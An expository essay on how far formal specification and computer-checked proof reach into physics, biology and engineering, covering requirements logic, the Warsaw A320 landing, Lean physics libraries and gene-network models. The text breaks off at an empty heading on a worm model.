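# How far formal specification reaches beyond mathematics into physics, biology and law

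## What a formal specification states and what it assumes

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written in a language with exact rules of meaning. These rules allow a computer to check whether a description of the system satisfies the specification. The practice comes from computer science, where engineers have long applied it to compilers and to the arithmetic units of processors. More recently, people have written formal specifications for parts of physics, biology, tax law and the control of vehicles. The main attraction is that a proof covers every case the description allows, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. But a proof does not show that the description fits the actual aircraft, patient or statute, and most of the difficulty outside mathematics lies in establishing that fit.

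### The basic tools

A formal language has fixed rules for which strings of symbols count as statements and what those statements mean. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs, "m : ℝ" declares that m is a real number and "0 < m" states that it is positive. A model is a simplified mathematical description of some part of the world. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives a very small model of a moving particle, which has a mass m and a velocity v but no other properties, such as charge or spin. An assumption is a statement that a proof uses without establishing it, in this case that m is positive. A proof leads from assumptions to a conclusion by steps that the rules of logic allow. For example, since m is positive and v² is never negative, the kinetic energy ½mv² is never negative.

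A proof assistant is a program that checks every such step. Lean accepts the proof about kinetic energy, but would reject it without the assumption about mass. Rocq and Isabelle are also proof assistants. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system found the proof.

A model checker searches every state that a model can reach for one that violates a stated property, so the user doesn't have to write a proof. Hillel Wayne, in *The World and the Machine*, models a bank that compares a cheque with the balance and then, in a separate step, withdraws the money. The property is that no balance falls below zero. Suppose an account holds 5 and two cheques arrive, for 4 and for 3. Both can pass the comparison before the bank pays either, and the account ends at −2. A model checker that tries every order of steps will find this sequence.

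Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time. It adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), so that "no account is ever overdrawn" becomes □(balance ≥ 0). It can also express deadlines. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) gives the example of a lift whose doors should begin to open within half a second if a passenger presses the open-doors button while the lift stands at a floor. In symbols, this is □(pressed ∧ standing → ◇≤0.5s opening).

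### Specification, domain knowledge and requirement

Jackson, a British software engineer, and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out how statements like these relate to what people want from a machine. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, among them what control is and what it means to refine a requirement. The result was "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), and its central scheme fits on one line:

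S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. K is domain knowledge, the statements about how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does. S is the specification of the machine, and it may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the world, such as a signal from a sensor or a command to a motor. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from S and K by logic alone. (Jackson's own essay of that year uses E, for environment, instead of K.) Jackson insists that checking this step should require no knowledge of the world beyond what K contains. All three can be written in a formal language, and in these terms a "formal specification" of safe driving or of a lawful tax decision is a formal R.

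In the lift example, the requirement R is that the car stops at the requested floor. The machine cannot observe the car directly, but it can switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. The assumptions K connect these to the car's movement: with the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds; a floor's sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it; and after the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. The specification S can then require the machine to run the motor upwards until the requested floor's sensor comes on, and then switch it off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, travels 8 more and stops a quarter of an inch below it. If the brake wears until the car travels 10 inches after the motor goes off, K is no longer true, and the car stops 1.75 inches above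 the floor even though the program still satisfies S.

Some requirements are easy to formalize but impossible for the machine to guarantee. Jackson gives the example of a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. This can be written in a line of logic, but no program can satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, because buttons and floor sensors do not identify passengers. Meeting the requirement would take different equipment.

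Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a tribute to Jackson's work, adds that the statements in S and K must be mutually consistent. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every conclusion, so a contradictory K could be used to "prove" any machine safe. Van Lamsweerde also separates the contents of K by how firmly they hold. Laws of nature always hold. A hypothesis such as "nobody uses the handbrake below −50°" may turn out false, and an expectation such as "the driver presses the accelerator when wanting to start" depends on people whom the machine cannot compel.

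### Designations

The formulas in R and K contain basic terms, and something must connect those terms to the world. Zave and Jackson's name for the connection is a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from their paper, describes it as an informal account of what a basic formal term means. Jackson's standard example is:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

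A designation pairs a symbol with a rule, in ordinary English, for recognizing the cases it covers. The rule "the mother of y" would leave it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count, and "the natural mother" would be unclear in cases of surrogacy. Even "genetic mother" could fail if medicine came to combine the genes of two women in one child. Jackson accepts that no recognition rule is perfect, a point legal theorists know as the open texture of ordinary words, and asks that it be good enough for the world in which the system will operate. "b is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

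A proof cannot check a designation, because its steps depend only on the form of the formulas, not on the descriptions of what their terms stand for. If "genetic mother" were replaced with "employer" throughout the designations and the formulas were left unchanged, every proof about Mother(x, y) would remain valid, though some of its premises would now be false. Jackson concludes that the claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the things they stand for.

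A specification should designate few terms, choose ones that observers can recognize reliably, and define everything else from them. For example, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin". "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one shuttle service at the same time. Jackson instead designates take-offs and landings, and defines a trip as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing.

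Definitions are safer than designations, and confusing the two hides assumptions. A warehouse can define its expected stock as the sum of all recorded receipts and issues. The actual stock is what someone would count on the shelves, and it needs its own designation. Equating the two figures assumes that nobody steals, which is part of the domain knowledge K and may be false. Jackson sees a more serious confusion behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because it registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Nobody had written down clearly what "shut" meant.

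### Reverse thrust and the Warsaw landing

Jackson's best-known illustration concerns reverse thrust, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. It is especially dangerous in the air, so designers lock it until the aircraft is down. Steve Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, sets the case out step by step. The software cannot sense directly that the aircraft is on the runway, but it can receive pulses from sensors on the wheels. With slightly adjusted wording, the argument runs:

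- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if wheel pulses are on.
- K1: wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Two substitutions lead from the specification S to the requirement R, and a proof assistant would accept them immediately. R is adjusted from Easterbrook's version, which allows reverse thrust "only when the aircraft is moving on the runway". An aircraft whose reversers never worked would satisfy that wording, but pilots also need reverse thrust to be available when the aircraft is on the ground.

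On a wet runway, tyres can aquaplane, or ride up on a film of water, and then the wheels may not turn. K2 is false in that case, because the aircraft is moving on the runway without its wheels turning. No pulses arrive, so the software keeps reverse thrust locked, as S requires. R fails even though the proof and the program contain no mistakes.

Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, describes the 1993 accident of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in these terms and warns that his account is simplified. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), however, the lock on the reversers did not depend on whether the wheels were turning. The reversers deployed only when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground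 spoilers, panels on the wing that help to brake the aircraft, would also rise if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They had a strong tailwind and were banking to the right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilots had set the reverser levers to full, but they could not override the lock. Once the left shock absorber was compressed, the spoilers and reversers began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

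The scheme fits the real aircraft with one substitution, which makes S "the reversers are available if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed" and K "both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground". The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the reversers responded once their condition held, so nothing suggests that the machine departed from S. K was false for nine seconds if "on the ground" includes an aircraft rolling on one main leg while its wings still carry much of its weight. Whether it does is a question of designation. If the designers meant "at least one main wheel is touching the runway", writing that down would have made it plain that this differs from both shock absorbers being compressed. If they meant "weight rests on both main legs", K was true, and the fault would lie in R, which allowed what happened at Warsaw.

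The Main Commission named the crew's incorrect decisions as the cause, and listed the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operations manual as factors that affected the crew's actions. The textbook version also misleads by presenting the false assumption as the whole cause. The Commission recommended that Airbus examine an emergency override. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would have weakened a lock meant to prevent reverse thrust in flight.

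Formal methods are also of some use in examining assumptions. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, rewrote the crew manual's description of the A320's brakes in diagrams with an exact meaning, which helped to identify ambiguities and omissions. Van Lamsweerde describes a technique that takes each doubtful assumption, negates it and searches for circumstances that would make the negation true. For example, a car might release its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move. The technique finds that the air conditioner also speeds up the engine, so the assumption can fail on a hot day. The search can find only what somebody already knows about cars. Easterbrook's example of what such a search might miss is a mouse that stows away in the wheel bay and exercises on a wheel during the flight.

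### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a conclusion follows from formal definitions and assumptions. Validation means judging whether those definitions and assumptions fit what people meant and how the world is. Easterbrook divides each into two checks. In verification, engineers check whether the program satisfies S, and whether S and K together yield R. In validation, they check whether they have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. Michael Jackson's *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture* (2004) lists four ways for a system to fail, which match these checks one for one. Warsaw is usually read as a case of relying on a property that the world did not have.

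Physics researchers now build shared libraries of results in Lean. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions about such results: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses what its author meant, and whether its assumptions are appropriate for the system under study. A proof assistant settles only the first. In the particle example, Lean guarantees that ½mv² is never negative when m is positive. A physicist has to judge whether a mass and a velocity describe a particle adequately for the purpose at hand, and measurement has to show whether an actual particle behaves that way.

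Easterbrook holds that validation is always subjective, which seems too strong for the question about assumptions. Whether wheels turn on a flooded runway is a matter of fact, and a trial with a fast aircraft on a wet runway would have refuted K2. But no trial can show that K lists everything that matters. It is harder to test whether a statement expresses what its author meant, because the statement has to be compared with a text or an intention rather than a measurement. People can still gather evidence by proving that a definition gives the right answer in known special cases, much as programmers run tests, or by checking whether several people who formalize the same text arrive at the same result.

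Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about how far formal specification reaches beyond mathematics. An existing formalization of a physical theory or a tax statute proves that one can be built, but is little evidence of how faithful it is or how much harder the next would be. Experiments in which several people or AI models formalize the same text measure how far they agree, though they may all misread it in the same way. Official records and accident reports test a formal rule against practice, but only in the cases that happened to arise. A theorem can set limits on a whole class of systems, including those that nobody has built yet, but only as far as its assumptions hold for them.

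## Physical theories as axioms and computer-checked proofs

Much of the domain knowledge K in an engineer's proof comes from physics, where the laws are already equations. An older question is whether those laws form a system in which the behaviour of ordinary matter follows from stated axioms. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed problems for the new century. The sixth was to find axioms, like those of geometry, for the physical sciences in which mathematics plays an important part, beginning with probability and mechanics. Andrei Kolmogorov supplied axioms for probability in the 1930s. In mechanics, Hilbert singled out Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that the laws of fluids follow from the motion of atoms in a suitable limit, which Boltzmann had indicated but not worked out.

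### From colliding particles to fluids

Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, worked it out for one idealized gas. Their derivation links three descriptions of the gas:

1. **Particles.** N hard spheres of diameter ε move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. Newton's laws serve as the axioms. The spheres move in a two- or three-dimensional box in which a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. Their starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent.
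2. **The Boltzmann equation.** N now grows without limit while ε shrinks to zero, at rates that keep α = Nε^(d−1) constant, where d is the number of dimensions. The number α measures how often particles collide. In the limit, the density n(t, x, v) of particles with velocity v at place x and time t obeys ∂n/∂t + v·∇n = αQ(n, n). The left side describes free flight, and Q counts the collisions that knock particles into and out of velocity v.
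3. **The fluid equations.** Finally α grows without limit, so the distance a particle travels between collisions shrinks to zero. The velocities around each point settle into a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, mean velocity and temperature. These quantities obey the equations of fluid mechanics: the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations if the gas starts close to equilibrium, and the compressible Euler equations in another version of the limit.

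Deriving the Boltzmann equation from particles was the harder step. The equation treats two particles that are about to collide as statistically independent. Particles that have already collided are no longer independent, so repeated collisions could make the equation fail. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that it holds for a short time, but the fluid limit needs it to hold for ever longer times as α grows. Deng and colleagues first removed the short-time restriction for a gas in infinite space, where the particles eventually fly apart. In a box, a few particles can collide any number of times, and the 2025 paper shows that such histories are too improbable to affect the limit.

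The theorem assumes that the fluid equations have a smooth solution over the period in question. The two limits can be taken one after the other, or ε and α can change together, but then α must stay far below √(log|log ε|). That expression grows extremely slowly, from about 1.8 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰ of the width of the box to only about 2.3 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The result therefore establishes where the fluid equations come from, but gives no useful error estimate for a real gas in a container.

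Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, objects that the spheres fill a fraction of the box proportional to Nε^d = αε, which goes to zero. The gas is therefore dilute at every stage and the derivation does not cover liquids, so Gao concludes that the sixth problem remains open. Gao accepts that the mathematics is rigorous, and Deng and colleagues state that their setting is a dilute gas, so the disagreement is mostly about how much Hilbert asked for. Gao also argues that the independence assumption breaks down in dense fluids, but the theorem does not cover them. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, a tribute written when Deng received a Fields Medal for this and other work, also limits the result to a rarefied gas of hard spheres. According to Kenig, attempts to get from particles to fluids without Boltzmann's equation have so far needed additional assumptions, such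 as artificial random forces.

### Special relativity in five axioms

Deng and colleagues wrote their proof for human readers. Logicians in Budapest have gone further with special relativity and fixed every symbol the theory may use. They work in first-order logic, which permits "for all" and "there exists" when speaking of individual things but not of sets of things. Andréka, Madarász and colleagues (2010), in *A logic road from special relativity to general relativity*, start with bodies and quantities. The basic statement W(m, b, x̄) means that body m assigns body b the coordinates x̄, three for space and one for time. Ph(p) means that p is a light signal. An observer is a body that assigns coordinates to something, and IOb(m) means that m is an inertial observer, one that does not accelerate. In the formulas below, x̄ₛ is the space part of x̄, xₜ is the time part, and evₘ(x̄) is the set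 of bodies that m locates at x̄. The axioms are:

- **AxFd.** Quantities obey the usual rules for addition, multiplication and order, and every positive quantity has a square root: ∀x ∃y (x = y² ∨ −x = y²).
- **AxPh.** For any inertial observer, light has the same finite speed everywhere and in every direction, and a light signal can leave in any direction: ∀m ∃cₘ ∀x̄ȳ IOb(m) → [∃p (Ph(p) ∧ W(m, p, x̄) ∧ W(m, p, ȳ)) ↔ |ȳₛ − x̄ₛ| = cₘ·|yₜ − xₜ|].
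- **AxEv.** All inertial observers assign coordinates to the same events: ∀mk IOb(m) ∧ IOb(k) → ∀x̄ ∃ȳ evₘ(x̄) = evₖ(ȳ).
- **AxSf.** An inertial observer stands still at the origin of its own coordinates: ∀m IOb(m) → ∀x̄ [W(m, m, x̄) ↔ x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0].
- **AxSm.** Observers use the same units. If two events are simultaneous for both m and k, then m and k agree on the distance between them: ∀mk IOb(m) ∧ IOb(k) → ∀x̄ȳx̄′ȳ′ [xₜ = yₜ ∧ x′ₜ = y′ₜ ∧ evₘ(x̄) = evₖ(x̄′) ∧ evₘ(ȳ) = evₖ(ȳ′) → |x̄ₛ − ȳₛ| = |x̄′ₛ − ȳ′ₛ|]. The speed of light is 1 for everyone: ∀m IOb(m) → ∃p [Ph(p) ∧ W(m, p, 0, 0, 0, 0) ∧ W(m, p, 1, 0, 0, 1)].

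The ban on faster-than-light travel is proved as a theorem rather than assumed as an axiom. If m and k are inertial observers and x̄ and ȳ are two different points on k's path in m's coordinates, then |ȳₛ − x̄ₛ| < |yₜ − xₜ|. The speed of light is set to 1, so k covers less distance than light would in the same time.

The proof supposes, for contradiction, that k outruns light between x̄ and ȳ. Then ȳ lies outside the cone formed by the light paths through x̄. Some plane through x̄ and ȳ touches that cone along a single line, and z̄ is an event on that line other than x̄. Every light path in the plane is parallel to the line x̄z̄, so no light path through ȳ meets that line.

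In k's own coordinates, k is at rest by AxSf, so x̄ and ȳ happen in the same place at different times, while z̄ still lies on a light path through x̄. Light that leaves k at one of the events x̄ and ȳ can return to k at the other if a mirror reflects it halfway, and this reflection can happen at an event w̄ on the light path through x̄ and z̄. By AxEv, m must also observe w̄. But in m's coordinates w̄ would have to lie both on the line x̄z̄ and on a light path through ȳ in the same plane, and these two lines never meet. So k cannot move faster than light. Nor can k move at exactly the speed of light, because a light signal could then accompany k through both x̄ and ȳ. In k's coordinates the signal would cover no distance, so no time would pass and the two events would be the same.

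Writing the proof this way shows what the result depends on. From AxSm, it needs only that the speed of light is not zero. AxPh is the main physical assumption, and experimenters have tested it since Michelson and Morley. The theorem covers only inertial observers, so it is narrower than the slogan that nothing can travel faster than light. It also needs at least two dimensions of space, because the proof uses a plane that touches the light cone. *Faster than light motion does not imply time travel* notes that with only one dimension of space, special relativity is compatible with observers that move faster than light.

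In *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory*, Stannett and Németi (2012) turned the argument into a machine-checked proof of about 1,430 lines. Most of the work went into geometry, such as deciding how to represent a plane and what makes two lines parallel. Besides the five axioms, their version assumes several facts about tangent planes, and that a change of observer turns lines into lines, planes into planes and light cones into light cones. According to a comment in the code, this last assumption can be proven, but the proof assistant had not checked such a proof. In *No Faster-Than-Light Observers (GenRel)*, Stannett, Higgins and colleagues (2025) later checked a corresponding theorem for general relativity, which states that whenever two observers meet, each finds the other moving more slowly than light.

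### How Physlib works

A short list of axioms suits a compact theory like special relativity, but most physicists start from the equations or model for their problem. Physlib, the main physics library for Lean, does the same. Its contributors choose a starting point and prove what follows from it, and someone else may later derive that starting point from a deeper theory. The library grew out of PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo, and anyone can contribute to it.

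Krippendorf and colleagues, for example, define a moving particle in Lean as a record with three entries: a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. Nobody can create a particle without supplying that proof. Proving that its kinetic energy is never negative then takes three commands. The first replaces the words "kinetic energy" with the formula ½mv², the second retrieves the stored proof about the mass, and the third works out the sign of the product. Later proofs about particles can use this result without proving it again.

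Lean would also have accepted the theorem if the definition had left out the ½, since mv² is never negative either. Physlib therefore also tests definitions against known special cases, symmetries and limits. For example, a test could require kinetic energy to equal the work a constant force does in bringing the particle from rest to speed v, and the definition without the ½ would fail. The core library also relies on human reviewers, while a separate part, PhyslibAlpha, accepts contributions after a lighter review. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are now very good at writing proofs but less reliable at choosing definitions, for which Lean offers no comparable check.

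A physical assumption can enter Lean as a hypothesis of a theorem ("if the mass is positive, then…") or as a new axiom, which Lean then accepts everywhere without proof. The Physlib project discourages adding axioms because physics contains theories that contradict one another. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, the speed of a light signal depends on how fast the observer is moving, but in relativity it does not. If contributors declared both assumptions as axioms, Lean could prove anything, as with a contradictory K. Both can be used as hypotheses in the same library, because each theorem states which theory it depends on.

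A theorem's hypotheses can still contradict one another, in which case the theorem holds only because nothing satisfies them. Ruling this out requires an example that meets all the conditions. Michael Douglas and colleagues produced one for the Glimm–Jaffe axioms of quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for elementary particles. These axioms list the properties a quantum field must have when time is treated mathematically as a fourth dimension of space. Krippendorf and colleagues report that Douglas's team constructed a free massive scalar field in Lean and proved that it satisfies the axioms. Experts chose the definitions and the strategy, and AI coding assistants helped to write the proofs. The first version assumed some mathematical results, which the team later proved or connected to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The example shows that the axioms are consistent,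 but the particles of a free field never interact, so it doesn't describe collisions or chemical bonds.

One physical concept may also need several formal definitions. A physicist can describe electromagnetism by its fields or by potentials from which the fields follow, and can treat either as smooth functions, as generalized functions called distributions, or as geometric objects called connections. Smooth functions are the simplest, but the field of a point charge becomes infinite at the charge, so no smooth function can represent it there. A library that allowed only one definition would make some results very hard to state. If it allows several, somebody must prove under which conditions they agree before a theorem about one can be applied to the others.

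### Errors in published proofs

Formalization has already exposed a false theorem in a standard reference. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass, and in the Standard Model of particle physics it consists of one pair of complex numbers, a doublet, at each point in space. A popular extension has two doublets. The potential assigns an energy to each choice of their values, and the model is stable only if this energy never falls below some fixed number. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a condition that they took to be necessary and sufficient for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add this result to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that the condition is not sufficient. In the case that Maniatis and colleagues call marginally stable, some potentials meet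 the condition but have no lower limit. Tooby-Smith gives an explicit counterexample, which Lean has checked.

The corrected condition shows where the difficulty lies. The potential can be written as

V = K₀J₂(k) + K₀²J₄(k)

where K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖² is the overall size of the two doublets, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative size and alignment. J₂ comes from the quadratic terms of the potential and J₄ from the quartic ones. For a fixed k with J₂ negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). That is a finite number for each k, but the numbers may fall without limit as k approaches a direction where J₄ is zero. The function ab + b⁴ behaves in this way. Along every straight line from the origin it has a lowest value, yet with b fixed at 1 it equals a + 1, which falls forever as a decreases. Tooby-Smith proved that V is stable exactly when J₄(k)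 is never negative and a single number c satisfies J₂(k)² ≤ 4cJ₄(k) wherever J₂(k) is negative. The same c must work for every k.

The error probably does little practical damage, because many physicists consider only the quartic terms when they discuss stability, and it does not affect those conclusions. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error formalization has found in a physics paper. The paper was among the first anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith chose it because it seemed likely to be correct. This suggests that similar errors are common, but too few papers have been formalized to estimate how common.

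In quantum information theory, the order of events was different. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns an experimenter who receives n quantum systems and must decide whether they are n copies of a state ρ or are in some state from a set Sₙ, for example the states without entanglement. The experimenter fixes how often the test may fail to recognize ρ. The lemma then gives the rate at which the best achievable probability βₙ of the opposite mistake shrinks:

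−(1/n) log βₙ → lim (1/n) min D(ρ^⊗n ‖ σ)

Here the minimum is over the states σ in Sₙ, and D, the relative entropy, measures how easily an experimenter can tell two states apart. In 2023, researchers working without a proof assistant found a gap in a proof published in 2010. The conclusion was correct, but nobody had proved it until Hayashi and Yamasaki, and separately Ludovico Lami, did so.

*A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) then formalized Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof and corrected minor imprecisions in it. Lean therefore confirmed a repair that people had already made. In October 2025 the formal proof still assumed a few standard facts, including the data processing inequality (no processing can make two states easier to tell apart). Lean tracks such unproved steps, so readers can see what the result still depends on.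 The errors in both cases were mathematical. Lean can be used to prove when a potential with two Higgs doublets is stable, but only experiments can show whether two Higgs doublets exist in nature.

### Infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations

The difference between a theorem about equations and a fact about the world became very plain in 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations for an incompressible fluid are

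∂u/∂t + u·∇u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly must remain smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which they call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean formalization, that blowup can occur under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that it can occur with no outside force at all. Their proof also has a computer-checkable version, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

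Real water and air never move at infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and incompressible, but the first assumption fails once the flow varies over distances as short as those between molecules, and the second fails once speeds approach the speed of sound. In the gas model used by Deng and colleagues, a finite number of spheres shares a fixed amount of energy, so no sphere can become infinitely fast. Their derivation of the fluid equations also assumes a smooth solution, so it applies only before a blowup. The 2026 theorems establish that solutions sometimes leave the conditions under which the equations describe a fluid.

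An engineer who puts the Navier–Stokes equations into K might want to prove that the flow in a pipe never exceeds a certain speed. The equations alone do not guarantee this for every smooth starting flow, so the proof must either cover only some starting flows or take the speed limit as an assumption.

### Fundamental laws and everyday matter

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates mathematical proofs of safety for AI systems and infrastructure, holds that the laws needed for a formal model of everyday matter are already known. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, which argues that the Standard Model and general relativity account for everything in everyday human experience. The claim covers energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts (a chemical bond involves less than 10) and excludes black holes, neutron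 stars and the early universe. Carroll claims that discoveries at deeper levels will not change the laws at the everyday level, but he does not claim that physics is nearly complete.

Some of Omohundro's critics doubt even this. One offered to bet that some common experience depends on unknown physics, and pointed to cosmic rays, which can exceed Carroll's energy limit. Omohundro replied that most cosmic rays are well below that limit and that nobody could easily produce the exceptions on purpose. The objection seems weak, since physicists have tested these laws very precisely and found no violation relevant to ordinary matter.

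The critics' other, much stronger argument is that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a bridge or a bearing from quantum field theory, because the computation is far too large. Engineers use different simplified models for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and fit many of them to measurements instead of deriving them. They add safety margins to cover effects the models leave out. One critic argued that someone who knew only the fundamental laws and had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms ice takes under pressure.

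A defender of Carroll's position answered that physicists do know how many of the levels connect, and roughly how much accuracy each simplification loses. For helium, calculations from the fundamental laws agree with measurement to within parts per million. For decades, the standard method for computing the electronic properties of semiconductors consistently underestimated an important one, the band gap. Researchers knew about the error but did not quietly adjust the method to remove it, which suggests that such calculations are not disguised fits to data. This is good evidence that the fundamental laws are right about ordinary matter. But a formal proof needs a guaranteed limit on the error of each simplification, which agreement with experiment does not provide. The defender thought the critics were probably right about formal verification.

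Omohundro also points out that a proof need not simulate anything. A mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx, so its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, and the mass can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Such proofs avoid having to compute every motion, although some properties of idealized physical systems are undecidable even when the laws are fully known. But the spring equation is itself one of the simplified models in dispute. An engineer gets k by measuring a spring, and the equation stops holding if the spring stretches too far or wears out.

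Omohundro accepts that engineering models combine physical theory with tests, and cites handbook tables for the viscosity of lubricants and the fatigue loads of ball bearings. Such tables can go into Lean as hypotheses, with their measurement conditions. Carroll's argument gives no reason to expect that theorems could replace the tables. The one full derivation from particles to fluids came more than a century after Hilbert asked for it and covers only hard spheres in a vanishingly thin gas.

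## Formal models of genes, cells and patients

Biologists mostly had descriptions in words rather than the equations that physicists had long before anyone wrote them in Lean. The embryologist Joseph Henry Woodger came to think that words were inadequate for biological theory. In *The Axiomatic Method in Biology* (1937), he took the symbolic logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and added ten undefined terms, including "part of", "before in time", "cell", "male gamete" and "environment of". He used these to define notions of genetics, embryology and taxonomy and to derive some of their basic relations.

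*Rethinking Woodger's Legacy in the Philosophy of Biology* (Nicholson and Gawne, 2014) describes a mixed reception for Woodger's book. One admiring reviewer expected it to terrify most biologists, and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane attacked some of its biological assumptions. Very few biologists knew symbolic logic or wanted to learn it. Nicholson and Gawne reject the common view that Woodger was simply ignored, since his 1945 essay gave English-speaking biologists the term "Bauplan" for a shared body plan, which they still use. But few built on his axioms, partly because of the notation and probably also because the axioms tidied up existing concepts and gave experimenters little new to measure.

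### Species, reactions and rates

The formal models that biologists use describe chemistry. A typical one lists the species (kinds of molecule), the reactions that make, change or destroy them, the rate of each reaction, and the starting amounts. The usual format is the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), which about 280 software tools support. An SBML file should also link each symbol to an entry in a public database of proteins or chemicals. These links serve as designations, and models without them can be hard to read. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, warn that "alpha" in an article and "alpha" in its code may refer to completely different things.

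A list of species becomes unmanageable when proteins have many sites that other molecules can modify. A protein with ten sites, each with or without a phosphate group, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible forms, and the basic version of SBML needs a separate species for each. In Kappa, a rule-based language, a modeller describes the protein and its ten sites once, and can then write a rule that a certain enzyme adds a phosphate at site 3, whatever the condition of the other nine. Using such a rule means assuming that the other sites don't affect this step, although in many proteins a change at one site affects another.

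### Two genes that repress each other

The same network can have several formal meanings. Suppose genes A and B each make a protein that blocks the other gene. In on/off logic, each gene is either on (1) or off (0), and its next state depends on the other:

A′ = ¬B,  B′ = ¬A

If A is on and B is off, the model stays in that state forever, because B being off keeps A on and A being on keeps B off.

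Differential equations replace the two states with concentrations a and b, which change smoothly. In convenient units, one version is

da/dt = 2.5/(1 + b²) − a,  db/dt = 2.5/(1 + a²) − b

where the fraction is the rate at which a cell makes the protein and the last term is the rate at which it loses it. At a = 2 and b = 0.5, production and loss balance exactly, since 2.5/1.25 = 2 and 2.5/5 = 0.5. The mirror image, a = 0.5 and b = 2, is equally stable. A solution that starts with more A than B can never cross over. The equations treat the two proteins alike, so if a and b were equal at any moment they would have to be equal at every moment, before and after.

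In the third reading, the state is a count of molecules. Each event makes or removes a single molecule, and the rates give only the probability of each event in the next instant. A usually stays dominant, but the cell may by chance lose its A molecules one after another before it makes new ones. B is then no longer blocked and takes over. This may be very improbable in any given hour, but it always remains possible, and over unlimited time the switch flips with probability 1.

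The property "if there is more A than B, there will always be more A than B", or a > b → □(a > b), is true of the on/off model and the differential equations but false of the random model. A model checker could correctly return both verdicts. For the random model, a more useful property sets a time limit and a probability, for example that A stays ahead for 24 hours with probability at least 0.999. Whether that holds depends heavily on the number of molecules, because the average wait for a flip grows very quickly with that number. Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a switch of this kind in the bacterium *E. coli* in 2000, and the cells kept their state after the signal that set it was gone. That result fits all three models, because a finite experiment cannot show whether a state lasts forever.

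### Checking a model of a developing worm

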